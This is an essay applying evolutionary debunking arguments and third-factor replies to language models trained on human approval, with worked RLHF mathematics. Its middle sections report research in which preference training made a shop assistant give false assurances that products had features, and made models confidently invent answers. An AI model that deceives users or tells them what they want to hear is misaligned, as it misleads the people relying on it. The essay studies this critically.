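# Third-factor replies to debunking arguments about preference-trained language models

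## Street's dilemma, and how language models are trained on approval

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions and writes text. Developers train most such models partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers then adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. But a person may prefer a wrong answer because it reads well or agrees with what they already thought. A history like this can be the basis for a debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief loses its support because the process that produced it was not sensitive to whether the belief is true. In moral philosophy, the best-known debunking arguments concern evolution. Some philosophers answer them with third-factor replies, which explain why beliefs match truths by something that accounts for both, without the truths causing the beliefs. Whether such a reply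 can also defend the answers of a preference-trained model depends on how the evolutionary argument works and what the training involves.

### The form of a debunking argument

James Garfield was the twentieth president of the United States. Suppose a woman believes this only because she assigned Garfield to heads and his predecessor, Rutherford Hayes, to tails, and tossed a coin. Once she remembers how she formed the belief, she should no longer hold it, even though it is true, because the coin would have landed the same way whoever had been president.

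Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, uses a coin toss to the same end and gives the argument a general form:

- Causal premise: X explains S's belief that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process, meaning one that does not track the truth.
- Conclusion: S's belief that p is unjustified.

The causal premise is hard to satisfy because every belief has some causes unrelated to its truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that does not discredit relativity. Kahane therefore requires that the off-track process leave no room in the explanation for a process that tracks the truth. He also discusses a suggestion that Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the disease first prompted those views, Marx may later have found good reasons for them, and those reasons could then have sustained his belief.

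A successful debunking argument removes a reason for believing something without showing that the belief is false. Epistemologists explain this with John Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undermining defeaters, which Frank Hofmann (2018) applies to the evolutionary case in *Evolution and Ethics*. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite. For example, an official list with another name in twentieth place would rebut the belief about Garfield. An undermining defeater, such as the coin, is a reason to distrust the source. In *Debunking arguments*, Daniel Korman (2019) gives the example of a reader who takes a book about events on a distant planet for a factual report, then learns that its author wrote it as fiction and had no information about any such planet. The reader should stop believing the book, although the events might by chance have happened. Similarly, all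 of a language model's answers could be true even if a debunking argument against it were sound. But the model's having given an answer would be no reason to accept it, and anyone who wanted to know about the twentieth president would have to look elsewhere.

### The Darwinian dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, framed the evolutionary argument as a dilemma for realism about value. Realism is the view that some evaluative truths, such as that pain is bad or that one ought to help one's children, don't depend on any of our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection.

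Street begins with the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that took a threat to its life as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few descendants. People across cultures judge that survival is worth pursuing, that their own children have a special claim on them and that favours deserve a return, which is roughly what one would expect if selection had been at work. On her account, selection acted on crude motivational tendencies, of a sort that chimpanzees seem to share, and those tendencies then shaped our moral judgements. She does not suppose that full-blown moral judgements are themselves heritable. Her argument requires only that if we had evolved more as lions did, with males strongly inclined to kill offspring that were not their own, our considered values would have differed to match. She admits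 that the evolutionary details are speculative and asks what would follow if the outline is right.

The realist now has to say how selection relates to the evaluative truths. If there is no relation, then selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Our values might still have ended up matching the truth, but only by great luck, because so many sets of values are logically possible. A realist who will not count on that luck must conclude that most of our evaluative judgements are probably mistaken. This is a stronger conclusion than that we have lost a reason to believe them, and it depends on the number of alternatives. A coin toss between Garfield and Hayes has an even chance of being right, while a random draw from the whole list of presidents would almost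 certainly be wrong. Street argues that centuries of moral reflection don't solve the problem, because we can only assess one value judgement by relying on others, and selection shaped those too.

The realist may instead assert a relation by claiming that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise evaluative truths, because this helped them to survive and reproduce. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that has to compete with others. Her own explanation is the adaptive link account. On this account, judging that we should help those who help us promoted reproduction because it got our ancestors to return favours, much as a reflex gets a hand off a hot surface, whether or not the judgement was true.

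She thinks the adaptive link account wins easily. It posits less, since it doesn't need independent evaluative truths. It is also clearer, because it is easy to see how noticing a fire or a predator helps an animal, while an irreducibly normative truth can't burn or eat anyone, so the realist must explain how grasping one helped. Finally, it explains more about the values people actually have. Humans have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Many people now reject that tendency on reflection, so a realist can hardly explain it by saying that the judgement behind it is true, whereas the advantage of helping kin and likely reciprocators explains it directly. The adaptive link account also explains why nobody makes certain judgements, such as that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it, since screaming at purple things was useless. The realist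 can insist that such a judgement is false, but that doesn't explain why nobody makes it.

Street held that the realist has only these two answers, because any relation between selection and truths independent of us would have to be a tracking relation. David Enoch and Derek Parfit deny this claim in their third-factor replies.

### What carries over from values to facts

How well a selective process promotes accurate beliefs depends on the subject matter. Street's dilemma does not imply that selection for reproductive success always makes beliefs inaccurate, and she exempts ordinary facts about fires, predators and cliffs. Any explanation of why beliefs about cliffs helped our ancestors has to mention the cliffs they could have fallen over, so the tracking account is the best available explanation of these beliefs. For other kinds of facts, it is not. Most organisms would gain nothing from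 detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and would use resources on the organs needed to do so.

Street writes that one could construct an analogous dilemma from any causal influence on our evaluative judgements, not only evolution, if two conditions hold. The influence must be extensive enough that treating it as distorting would lead to scepticism, and there must be a scientifically better explanation than the tracking account. Street is discussing values, but for a language model's factual answers, the conditions raise two questions about training. How much of the model's output is due to approval, and can one explain what raters approve without mentioning which answers are correct?

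Moving from values to a model's factual answers also rules out Street's own response to the dilemma. She takes the sceptical result as a reason to give up realism, not to conclude that our values are mostly mistaken. She holds that evaluative truth is a function of our evaluative attitudes, in which case it is no surprise that the attitudes selection gave us fit it fairly well. Korman calls arguments like hers conditional, because they are a problem only for people who hold a certain theory, and contrasts them with sceptical arguments, which challenge the beliefs themselves. A debunking argument about a model's factual answers has to be sceptical, and its opponents cannot answer it by defining correctness as approval, since hardly anyone would maintain that Garfield was the twentieth president because people approve of that answer.

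Someone replying to a debunking argument can ask what the debunker is entitled to demand. Katia Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, reports an example of Street's in which one person learns at school that Hayes was the twentieth president and another acquires the belief from a hypnotist. (Hayes was actually the nineteenth.) The teacher aims to impart true beliefs and the hypnotist does not, which is why only the hypnotist's involvement undermines the belief. Street concludes that a person cannot rationally keep a belief without a good reason to think it true, where a good reason may not presuppose the beliefs under challenge. Vavova objects that this proves far too much. If we set aside everything we have learned through the senses, we have no way to vouch for the senses, and the resulting scepticism does not depend on evolution. A debunker who wants a more limited conclusion needs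 evidence that the particular process leads to error. This seems right, and it applies to models as well. We cannot vouch for all of a model's answers while assuming none of them, but this is a general sceptical worry that would arise even if raters had played no part in the model's training.

Hofmann finds a different gap in the argument. He argues that evolution shaped the cognitive processes that now produce our moral attitudes but is not itself a cognitive process, and that only the reliability of those processes bears directly on whether the attitudes are justified. Perception is his counterexample to a quick inference from evolutionary origins to unreliability, because evolution shaped it too and it is reliable. A language model's training is related to its answers in much the same way. Training fixes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a separate computation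 runs when somebody asks about the twentieth president. That computation might be reliable even if the training rewarded only approval. So the debunker still has to connect what the training rewarded to how the finished model answers, which requires knowing what happens in training.

### Preference training, step by step

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they repeatedly adjust the model's parameters on a very large body of text so that it gets better at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. The resulting model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Developers often then tune it further on example conversations. The base policy, written π_base, is the model's distribution over responses at this point, before any preference training. Pretraining text contains a good deal about American presidents, and a rival to the third-factor reply holds that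 a model's accuracy comes from that text. For illustration, suppose that the base policy answers the question about the twentieth president with Garfield 60% of the time and Hayes 40% of the time.

Next, the developers collect approval from raters, who are usually paid annotators. A rater sees the question with two responses, one naming Garfield and the other Hayes, and chooses the better one. The developers gather such choices from many raters across many prompts.

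No group of people could judge every response a model might give, so the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard mathematics. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference training.) The reward model gives each response a score r, and the developers fit the scores so that they account for the recorded choices as well as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

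P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of winning, and response a's chance approaches 1 as its lead grows. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to both leaves the probability unchanged. If 80% of raters prefer the Garfield answer to the Hayes answer, the fitted difference is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39.

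The developers then optimize the language model against these scores. They look for a new policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible for each prompt:

average of r(x, y) under π − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term is the reward that the policy's responses earn on average. The second is a penalty for leaving the base policy: KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when the two are the same. Without a penalty the best policy would give only the highest-scoring response, including in cases where the reward model had scored some odd piece of text too high. The number β is the optimization pressure. When β is large the penalty counts for little, and the policy moves further towards whatever scores well. The problem has an exact solution, which the algorithms used in practice approximate:

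π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. In the example, the odds for Garfield start at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. With β = 1, the reward difference multiplies those odds by 4, which gives 6 to 1, so the trained model outputs Garfield 86% of the time. With β = 2, the factor is 16 and the model outputs Garfield 96% of the time.

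A developer can also leave the base policy unchanged and apply the reward model when a question comes in, drawing N responses and returning the one with the highest score. In this method, called best-of-N selection, N plays the role of β. If the score depends only on which president a response names, four draws are enough to return Garfield about 97% of the time.

Now suppose 80% of the raters prefer Hayes, perhaps because they half remember the order of the presidents. With the same procedure, the probability of the answer Garfield drops from 60% to 27% at β = 1 and to 9% at β = 2. No quantity in the procedure distinguishes this run from the successful one, because who was president is not an input. The optimization uses only the base policy and the reward, which is a prediction of approval.

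Some training does base the reward on correctness. Shapira and colleagues contrast learned rewards with verifiable ones, which a program such as a proof checker or a set of unit tests computes from the answer itself. A script that compared each response with a list of presidents would supply a verifiable reward, and it would favour Hayes only if somebody had made a mistake in writing it. A reward model is built to predict raters' preferences, so if raters favour Hayes, it can favour Hayes without containing a mistake.

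Approval thus plays the role in training that reproductive success plays in Street's argument. The parallel is loose, partly because raters can often look up the facts, whereas our ancestors couldn't look up evaluative truths. It is also loose because a model's "beliefs" here are only what it presents as true in its answers, which leaves open whether models have beliefs at all.

Truth can affect preference training only through the raters' judgement or through what the base policy already contains, because it is not itself an input. Why, then, should anyone expect the outputs to be true?

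## The case that approval training undermines a model's answers

A debunker would reply that the training gives nobody a reason to expect this. The strongest version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Selection: Preference training makes a model more likely to give an answer the more approval the reward model predicts for it.
2. Divergence: An answer can win approval without being true.
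3. Superfluity: Approval explains why the model gives the answer it gives, so the answer's truth adds nothing to the explanation.
4. No support: Therefore, unless we have an independent reason to think that approval and truth coincide, a model's giving an answer is no reason to believe it.

Suppose that, across a large set of yes-or-no questions, a model answers yes to 90% of those where yes is correct and to 10% of those where it is wrong. A yes is then nine times as likely when it is correct, so someone who began with even odds should become 90% confident. If the two percentages were equal, a yes would not change the odds. The conclusion that the model's answers provide no support could therefore mean that the percentages are equal, or only that we have no reason to think they differ. The debunker needs different evidence for each claim.

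### What raters reward

Selection closely describes preference training, but not all training. *EvidenceRL* (2026), a paper on training models to keep their claims consistent with supplied evidence, notes that more recent methods replace human feedback with automated measures of factuality. The argument doesn't apply to what a model learns from those measures.

The divergence between approval and truth is also hard to deny. Raters who half remember the order of the presidents will reward the wrong answer "Hayes". *EvidenceRL* describes human feedback as poorly calibrated for factual accuracy and says it often rewards plausibility over verifiability.

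DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, comes close to endorsing the whole argument. DeVilling argues that raters comparing two answers prefer the comprehensive, polished one and mark down answers that admit uncertainty. On this account, the reward model learns this preference, and the language model ends up asserting things by default. In one of DeVilling's examples, a user asks a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. The model says it is 3:47 PM, then withdraws the answer when the user points out that it has no access to real-time data. In another, a user asks for code that uses a hypothetical library called FastJSON, and the model supplies plausible code and claims that the library is much faster than the standard one.

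DeVilling takes the diagnosis from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar must keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter is indifferent to it. DeVilling leaves the speaker's state of mind out of the criterion so that it can apply to a machine. In this version, a statement is bullshit when its force depends on the impression it will make rather than on the evidence for it. DeVilling argues that RLHF meets this criterion by design, because it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone. The paper describes the result as "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", meaning that training never pushes a model towards an answer because the answer is true.

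This goes well beyond Divergence. Training can reinforce true answers even though truth is not an input to the optimization, as it reinforced the answer "Garfield" when most of the raters knew who was president. Truth would carry no gradient only if raters' choices were unrelated to correctness. DeVilling has no data on that, and describes the paper as conceptual and its examples as illustrative. The paper does cite a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to patients' questions over physicians' answers, although nobody had independently assessed their accuracy. So people can approve an answer without checking it, but the chatbot's answers may also have been more accurate.

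DeVilling's best example supports a narrower conclusion. Suppose a model answers 50 trivia questions with an internal confidence of 70% in each, and gets 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it words every answer as "The answer is X", so a reader who trusts them all will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling calls this deceptive. Yet a trivia answer with a 70% chance of being right is quite good evidence. The confident tone is not evidence, since it is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. If raters do favour confident wording, as some experiments on reward models suggest, a debunking argument against a model's tone will be much easier to make than one against the content of its answers.

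DeVilling's remedy also concerns tone. DeVilling proposes that training keep the ratio of the confidence an answer expresses to the evidence that supports it close to 1, but admits that how to measure the evidence is an open problem.

### Measuring indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, also start from Frankfurt, but they run experiments. They define bullshit as discourse meant to manipulate an audience's beliefs and delivered with disregard for its truth. To measure the disregard, they compare two things for each statement. One is p, the probability the model puts on the statement when the researchers ask about it in a multiple-choice question, which they treat as the model's internal belief. The other is y, which is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false. The Bullshit Index is

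BI = 1 − |corr(p, y)|, where corr(p, y) = ((m₁ − m₀) / s) · √(q(1 − q))

Here m₁ is the average of p over the statements the model claims are true, m₀ is the average over those it claims are false, s is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. If the claims follow p closely, the correlation is near 1 and the index is near 0. A model that systematically lies also scores near 0, because its correlation is near −1 and the formula uses the absolute value. An index near 1 means that the claims are almost uncorrelated with p. The index doesn't measure correctness, and a model that sincerely repeats its mistakes will score low.

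The main experiment takes place in a simulated shop. An assistant helps a customer choose among three products, of which the customer can see only the prices. For the cheapest product, the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted, for instance whether a television could play 3D films. In a third of the 3,600 scenarios they told the assistant that the product had the feature, in a third that it lacked it, and in a third they told it nothing. Another language model then classified what the assistant said. The researchers tested two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after preference training for immediate user satisfaction. For Llama-3-8b, the assistant's claims came out as follows, with the remaining responses leaving the matter open:

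| Assistant's information | Says feature is present, before training | Says feature is present, after | Says feature is absent, before | Says feature is absent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature is present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| None | 20.9% | 84.5% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Feature is absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

The training worked, in that more than 80% of responses afterwards received the top satisfaction rating, but the Bullshit Index rose from 0.379 to 0.665. Liang and colleagues attribute the rise to a change in what the models reported, not to worse internal estimates. If they are right, a debunking argument against the assistant's assurances would not apply to every answer the same model could give if asked in another way.

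The table also shows how much less a customer should trust the assistant's assurances after the training. Suppose the customer thinks the feature is as likely to be present as absent, and the assistant knows which. An assurance that the product has the feature should have raised the customer's confidence from 50% to 88% before the training, but should raise it only to 59% afterwards. An admission that the feature is missing should have made the customer 94% confident of its absence before the training and 96% confident after it. Training made these admissions rarer, but the assistant still hardly ever made one falsely. This is to be expected if customers dislike hearing that the cheapest product won't do, because the assistant would then get little reward for saying so when it isn't true. So even in this case, approval training undermined only the welcome answers.

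These percentages do not measure error rates for language models in general. The models were small, and the researchers chose the cheapest product because honesty about it could disappoint the customer. Raters comparing answers about American presidents seldom have such a stake in the result. Some of the paper's other figures are less reliable. An appendix reports an index of 0.952 and a correlation of −0.48 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but under the formula that correlation would give an index of 0.52.

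The paper also reports a large rise in paltering, or making literally true statements that mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. The estimated harm of paltering to customers' decisions nearly doubled after training. People asked to identify this and three other kinds of bullshit agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, so the exact rates are doubtful. But paltering is a problem for any attempt to settle the debate by marking each statement true or false, because these misleading statements would be marked true.

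### Whether approval makes truth superfluous

Superfluity is the claim that once we have mentioned approval, we don't need truth to explain a model's answer. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine a similar step in arguments that language models have no minds. In some of those arguments, the claim is that we don't need a mental state to explain what a model does. For example, a model may report having experiences, but it learned from human text full of such reports, so we needn't suppose that it has any. In others, the claim is that a model's history rules out the mental state altogether. Emily Bender and colleagues, for example, argued that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, which would mean that understanding can't explain a model's coherent text. Both kinds of argument can appeal to how developers trained the model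 or to how it works now, such as the claim that it only multiplies matrices.

Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for a superfluity argument: the debunking explanation must be incompatible with the one it is meant to replace, and it must be the better explanation. They think debunkers often fail to meet the first condition. One example is the argument that a model isn't reasoning because it is only predicting the next word. Prediction and reasoning are compatible, because some next words, such as the last word of a syllogism, are hard to predict without reasoning, and a model could have learned to reason by learning to predict them.

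The same objection applies to approval. Suppose a rater looks up the twentieth president and then chooses the Garfield answer. The approval explains why the model later answers Garfield, and the fact that Garfield was the twentieth president explains the approval. Similarly, a nurse writes down 39 degrees because the thermometer reads 39. Once we know the reading, knowing the patient's temperature doesn't help us predict what the nurse will write, but it would be odd to conclude that the temperature doesn't help explain it. Superfluity is therefore true only where something other than correctness explains the approval. It seems true of the shop assistant's false assurances, which customers would like to hear whatever the product can do, but it is false of answers that raters approved because they had checked them.

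On the second condition, debunking a model's answers is easier to defend than debunking the claim that it has a mind. Grzankowski and colleagues complain that "it predicts the next word" fits any output and so predicts none in particular. The appeal to approval is more informative. It predicts that training for customer satisfaction will produce more assurances, including false ones, as happened in the shop. But parsimony doesn't support debunking the answers. If mental states explain nothing in a model, we may have no reason to believe it has any, whereas Garfield was president whether or not we need to mention him to explain what a model says.

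Exclusion arguments carry over in a limited form. A model's history can rule out that its answer responds to the facts, but not that the answer is correct, since even a coin toss can produce a true belief. A model with no access to a clock isn't responding to the time in Tokyo, and the shop assistant wasn't responding to a feature it had no information about. These arguments are sound, but they depend on missing information and would hold even if no rater had ever compared two answers. Grzankowski and colleagues object that exclusion arguments about minds must prove a negative, often by relying on a disputed theory of what understanding or consciousness requires. The negative is easy to establish in the clock case but looks false in the presidents case, because the base policy comes from text that discusses the presidents.

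Superfluity also faces Hofmann's point that the origin of a cognitive process does not settle whether it is reliable. *The Debunking Challenge to Realism* (Levy and Levy 2016) discusses a version of this point from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. Biologists distinguish the ultimate causes of a trait, such as the advantages that led birds to evolve migration, from the proximate causes, such as how a bird finds its way now. Mogensen argues that moral debunkers confuse the two. Even if moral truth played no part in selection, we could still have evolved a capacity to recognise it.

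Levy and Levy accept the distinction between ultimate and proximate causes but say that ultimate causes can be evidence about proximate ones. If a thrush's migration evolved when North and Central America had more similar climates than they do today, the bird probably tracks the climate and adjusts rather than following a fixed route southwards. Similarly, if selection did not depend on truth, a truth-tracking mechanism is less likely, though still possible. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and the Moral Niche* (2016) goes further and argues that the distinction, properly understood, cannot affect debunking arguments, because the two sorts of cause are complementary.

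For language models, the evidential reading seems right. What developers rewarded is evidence about what the finished model computes, and the strength of that evidence depends on how flexible the computation is. Levy and Levy point out that evolved traits can be very sensitive to their surroundings. A fruit fly's eye normally has about 1,000 light-receptor cells, but about 1,100 if the fly develops at 15°C and 750 at 30°C. The shop assistant's answers also remained sensitive to its information after training, though the association between what it knew and what it claimed fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers can test a model by asking it questions to which they know the answers, whereas philosophers arguing about evolution have to infer our present reliability partly from a speculative history.

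### From possible error to probable error

Even if we granted Superfluity for some class of answers, the debunker would still have to derive No support from Divergence. Divergence is only the claim that a false answer can win approval. Every source of information has some comparable weakness; encyclopaedias, for example, contain misprints. The imaginary model that answered yes to 10% of the questions where yes was incorrect satisfies Divergence, but its yes was still strong evidence.

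Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, argues that a debunker has to show that error is probable and not merely possible. Suppose you believe that the wall in front of you is green. A sceptic who has done no tests tells you that your senses might be deceiving you. An optometrist tells you that your test results suggest blue-green colour blindness. Most of us ignore the sceptic, who has shown only that error is possible, and worry about the optometrist, who has given evidence that it is probable.

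The evolutionary debunking argument needs two separate premises. Off-track is the premise that evolutionary forces select for fitness and not for moral truth. Gap is the premise that the beliefs that promote fitness differ from the moral truths. Without Gap, Off-track does not undermine moral beliefs, because a process that selects for one thing can reliably produce another if the two are correlated. In preference training, the equivalent of Off-track is true by construction, since the reward is a prediction of approval. The equivalent of Gap is an empirical claim about particular questions and particular raters. DeVilling's claim that truth carries no gradient sounds convincing largely because DeVilling treats the first premise as if it established the second.

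Vavova also rejects Street's appeal to the huge number of possible sets of values. She objects that this argument does not depend on evolution and would count equally against all our other beliefs. The same objection applies to the argument that a model could give billions of different replies to a question, few of them correct, because a reference librarian could too.

The debunker can retreat to the weaker reading of No support, on which we don't know how often approval and truth coincide, and shouldn't rely on an instrument of unknown reliability. This reading doesn't require us to think that the model is probably wrong. It is more reasonable for models than for morality, because we can check a model against reference books, experts and marked examinations. So we can ask for independent evidence about a model without falling into general scepticism.

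On the weaker reading, however, the facts about approval add nothing to the argument, because we should be just as cautious about an unfamiliar instrument if we knew nothing of its history. To make those facts relevant, the debunker has to show that approval and truth diverge for the answers in question. The shop experiment showed this for one kind of answer, but it gives no reason to doubt what a model says about presidents.

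Where such evidence does exist, a defender of the model can't simply point to an answer that looks right. That would be like a patient responding to an optometrist's doubts about their colour vision by insisting that they can see the wall is green. Vavova suggests that labelled colour cards would help, because they provide a check that doesn't rely on the patient's colour vision. A set of questions with known answers could do the same for a model. But people also want to ask models questions without known answers, and for those, good test results are reassuring only if there is some reason to expect that the answers people approve of will still be true.

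## The third-factor reply: Enoch, Parfit and its version for language models

A third-factor reply would supply such a reason. In reply to Street, David Enoch and Derek Parfit each describe how our beliefs could have come to match the evaluative truths even though those truths never influenced what we believe.

### Enoch: survival is at least somewhat good

Enoch (2010) says in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* that the realist's hardest task is to explain a correlation. If realism is true and we are not hopeless judges, our beliefs about what is good or what we have reason to do match the truth more often than chance would predict. When two things match, one usually explains the other. A thermometer reading matches the temperature because the temperature causes the reading. A club's list of members matches its membership because being on the list makes someone a member.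 Enoch's realist can't give either kind of explanation, because on this view believing that pain is bad does not make it bad, and truths about what is bad are causally inert. Pain makes an animal pull its foot away, but the badness of the pain has no further effect, so it can't cause the belief that pain is bad.

The remaining possibility is that something else explains both. Two clocks in different rooms can agree all day without affecting each other, because the same person set them. Leibniz used this picture for the agreement between mind and body, with God setting the clocks, and called it pre-established harmony. Enoch offers an evolutionary explanation of the same kind, without God:

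1. Selection favours creatures that survive and reproduce.
2. Survival is at least somewhat good.
3. Creatures that value what helps them survive are more likely to survive, so selection pushed our ancestors' evaluative beliefs in that direction.
4. Those beliefs therefore tend to be true.

The second premise is the evaluative one. As Horn points out in *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism*, it is a rough claim that survival has value in most circumstances, not a definition of goodness. Survival may be good only because it makes other good things possible.

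The fact that food keeps a hungry child alive explains, through natural selection, why people think feeding the child is good. It also helps explain why feeding the child is good, because keeping the child alive is part of what makes the act good, much as having three straight sides makes a figure a triangle. Philosophers call this non-causal relation grounding. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, follows Selim Berker in reading third-factor replies as claims about grounding, and lists other natural facts that philosophers have used in place of survival, including pain, consciousness and well-being.

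The version about pain is perhaps the easiest to follow. Horn imagines a utilitarian who holds that pleasure is good and pain bad in themselves. Pain usually signals injury, so animals that treat it as bad avoid injury and live longer. Selection would then leave them with the true belief that pain is bad, and a biologist could explain why they have that belief without mentioning that it is true.

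A defender of this reply can accept everything in Street's adaptive link account. Enoch adds only that the judgements that account explains are mostly true. Horn calls the resulting view "indirect tracking", but the name is slightly misleading, because on this view selection does not respond to moral truth at all. As Horn says, believing that we should care for our children would have been just as adaptive if we had a fundamental duty to kill them. On a tracking account, by contrast, different facts would have led to different beliefs. For example, our ancestors would not have come to believe there was a cliff if there had been none.

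### What Enoch leaves unexplained

Enoch tries to explain only an imperfect match between people's beliefs about value and the truth, since no realist thinks that people are always right about value. A weak correlation needs less explanation than a strong one. Selection could have given our ancestors a rough set of values that later generations improved by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies. He also allows that the correlation might have no explanation. That would count against realism without refuting it, since a theory that leaves one fact unexplained can still be more plausible overall than its rivals.

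Even if the explanation succeeds, it leaves a coincidence. The realist no longer has to explain separately why our beliefs about pain, children and so on each match the truth, but still has to explain why the thing that selection happens to favour is good. Enoch admits that this match may involve some luck. However, he doubts that selection could have favoured anything other than survival and reproduction, and he thinks that other abilities evolution gave us, such as mathematical reasoning, involve similar luck.

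Doubting whether selection could have favoured anything else helps less than it seems to. Selection favours reproduction in every species, but what promotes reproduction varies. If we had evolved as Street's lions did, the first three steps of Enoch's argument would still have been true, but we might have approved of infanticide. So the fourth step depends on how our ancestors survived, as well as on the value of survival.

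Horn raises a related objection. Someone could accept that survival is at least somewhat good and still think that natural beauty is far more important and that we should all sacrifice our lives to increase it. They could even think that excruciating suffering is good enough to outweigh survival. Countless consistent moral systems include Enoch's premise and disagree with almost everything else we believe. Explaining why our own system is roughly right therefore requires further premises about how much survival matters compared with other things. This seems to me the most important weakness for anyone hoping to reuse the argument, because it would remain even if everybody granted Enoch's premise.

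A separate dispute, about circularity, is whether a realist may assume any evaluative premise at all when the reliability of evaluative beliefs is in question.

### Parfit: an ability to respond to reasons

Parfit's reply, in *On What Matters* (2011), starts from a general ability to respond to reasons rather than a particular value. He argues that natural selection favoured ancestors who had this ability. Someone who sees vultures circling has a reason to believe there is a carcass nearby, and people who recognise such reasons will find more food. Once people have the ability, they can use it on questions that made no difference to survival, including what is worth caring about.

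Many philosophers find it mysterious that we could know about truths that never affect us. Parfit compares us with computers, which reliably answer mathematical questions correctly even though numbers don't affect their circuits. A computer that multiplies 17 by 6 displays 102 because of how its parts work, and the answer is correct because the way they work corresponds to the rules of multiplication.

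Parfit later added that selection did not greatly influence all of our normative beliefs. His example is the belief that everyone's well-being matters equally, which would have done little to help our ancestors have more children than their neighbours. A debunker could answer that the belief is a by-product of two useful tendencies, an aversion to suffering and a habit of generalising. That answer partly supports Parfit, because a habit of generalising is the sort of thing he means by a general ability. But it doesn't explain why people generalised from an aversion to suffering. An egoist who tells everyone to look after themselves is also generalising, and selection may well have determined which starting point we find attractive.

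The two replies make different claims about what selection did. For Enoch, selection pushed us towards certain beliefs, and those beliefs are mostly true because of what they are about. For Parfit, selection gave us a way of forming beliefs, and most of the beliefs came later. If Enoch is right, we should expect mistakes where what was adaptive is not good, as with the tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. Parfit can explain how people came to reject that tendency by reasoning about it, whereas Enoch has to rely on later reasoning to correct the beliefs that selection favoured. But Parfit's reply needs its own extra premise, that the ability people use to find carcasses can also be used to find out what matters.

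Parfit's reply is also a third-factor reply, but in a looser sense. In Enoch's version, the fact that food tends to keep a child alive helps to make it good to feed the child and also explains the belief that it is good. Parfit appeals instead to an ability to respond to reasons, which explains only the belief, because the ability does not make anything a reason. Neither account requires the truths to cause the beliefs.

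Computers are good at arithmetic because engineers who already knew arithmetic built them and tested the results. This weakens the comparison between computers and us, because nobody who already knew what we have reason to do supervised natural selection. The comparison may suit a language model better, since a rater who knows some arithmetic is more like the engineer.

### From moral beliefs to a model's answers

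Neither Enoch nor Parfit was writing about language models, so any version of their reply for preference-trained models is a reconstruction. A defender of such a model needs a factor that explains why the answers raters approve are often correct. Three plausible candidates are the evidence that raters can consult, the usefulness of accurate answers, and a general competence that the model acquires on questions raters can check and applies to other questions.

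A case from Koon shows why the defender has to name a specific third factor. A physicist gives Pete a black box that clicks and tells him that it detects morphic resonance fields, which Pete has never heard of. Pete phones the manufacturer and learns that the box is a defective metronome. He should stop believing that it detects the fields, even though he still has no idea what they are. According to Koon, this is because something selected or designed for one job will usually fail at another job picked at random, as a heart would fail at arithmetic. So if we know only that developers trained a model to win approval, and nothing about how approval relates to truth, we should not expect the model to be good at telling the truth.

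But more specific knowledge can override this presumption. Someone who knew only that bark protects a tree from the elements would not expect it to cure headaches, but willow bark contains salicin, from which chemists derived aspirin. For a language model, the third factor has to play the role of salicin, by explaining why training on raters' preferences would also lead to true answers. Koon thinks that the moral realist cannot identify such a factor without relying on the moral intuitions under challenge. We are better off with factual answers, because we can look at what raters were able to check.

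A third-factor reply needs more than the claim that raters value accuracy at least somewhat, for the reason Horn gave about survival. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to an answer's score if the answer is correct and 2 if it is polished. Suppose also that the base policy gives only two answers to some question, a plain correct one and a polished wrong one, with equal probability. The wrong answer scores 1.5 points more, so at β = 1 training reduces the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 18%, even though the reward model rewards correctness.

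The same reward model can improve accuracy when the base policy is different. If half the answers are correct, half are polished, and polish is equally common among correct and incorrect answers, the same training raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 62%. Polish doesn't affect this share because it benefits correct and incorrect answers equally. So it is enough for the defender to show that the other things raters like don't favour wrong answers, even if raters care more about some of those things than about accuracy.

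### Evidence open to the rater

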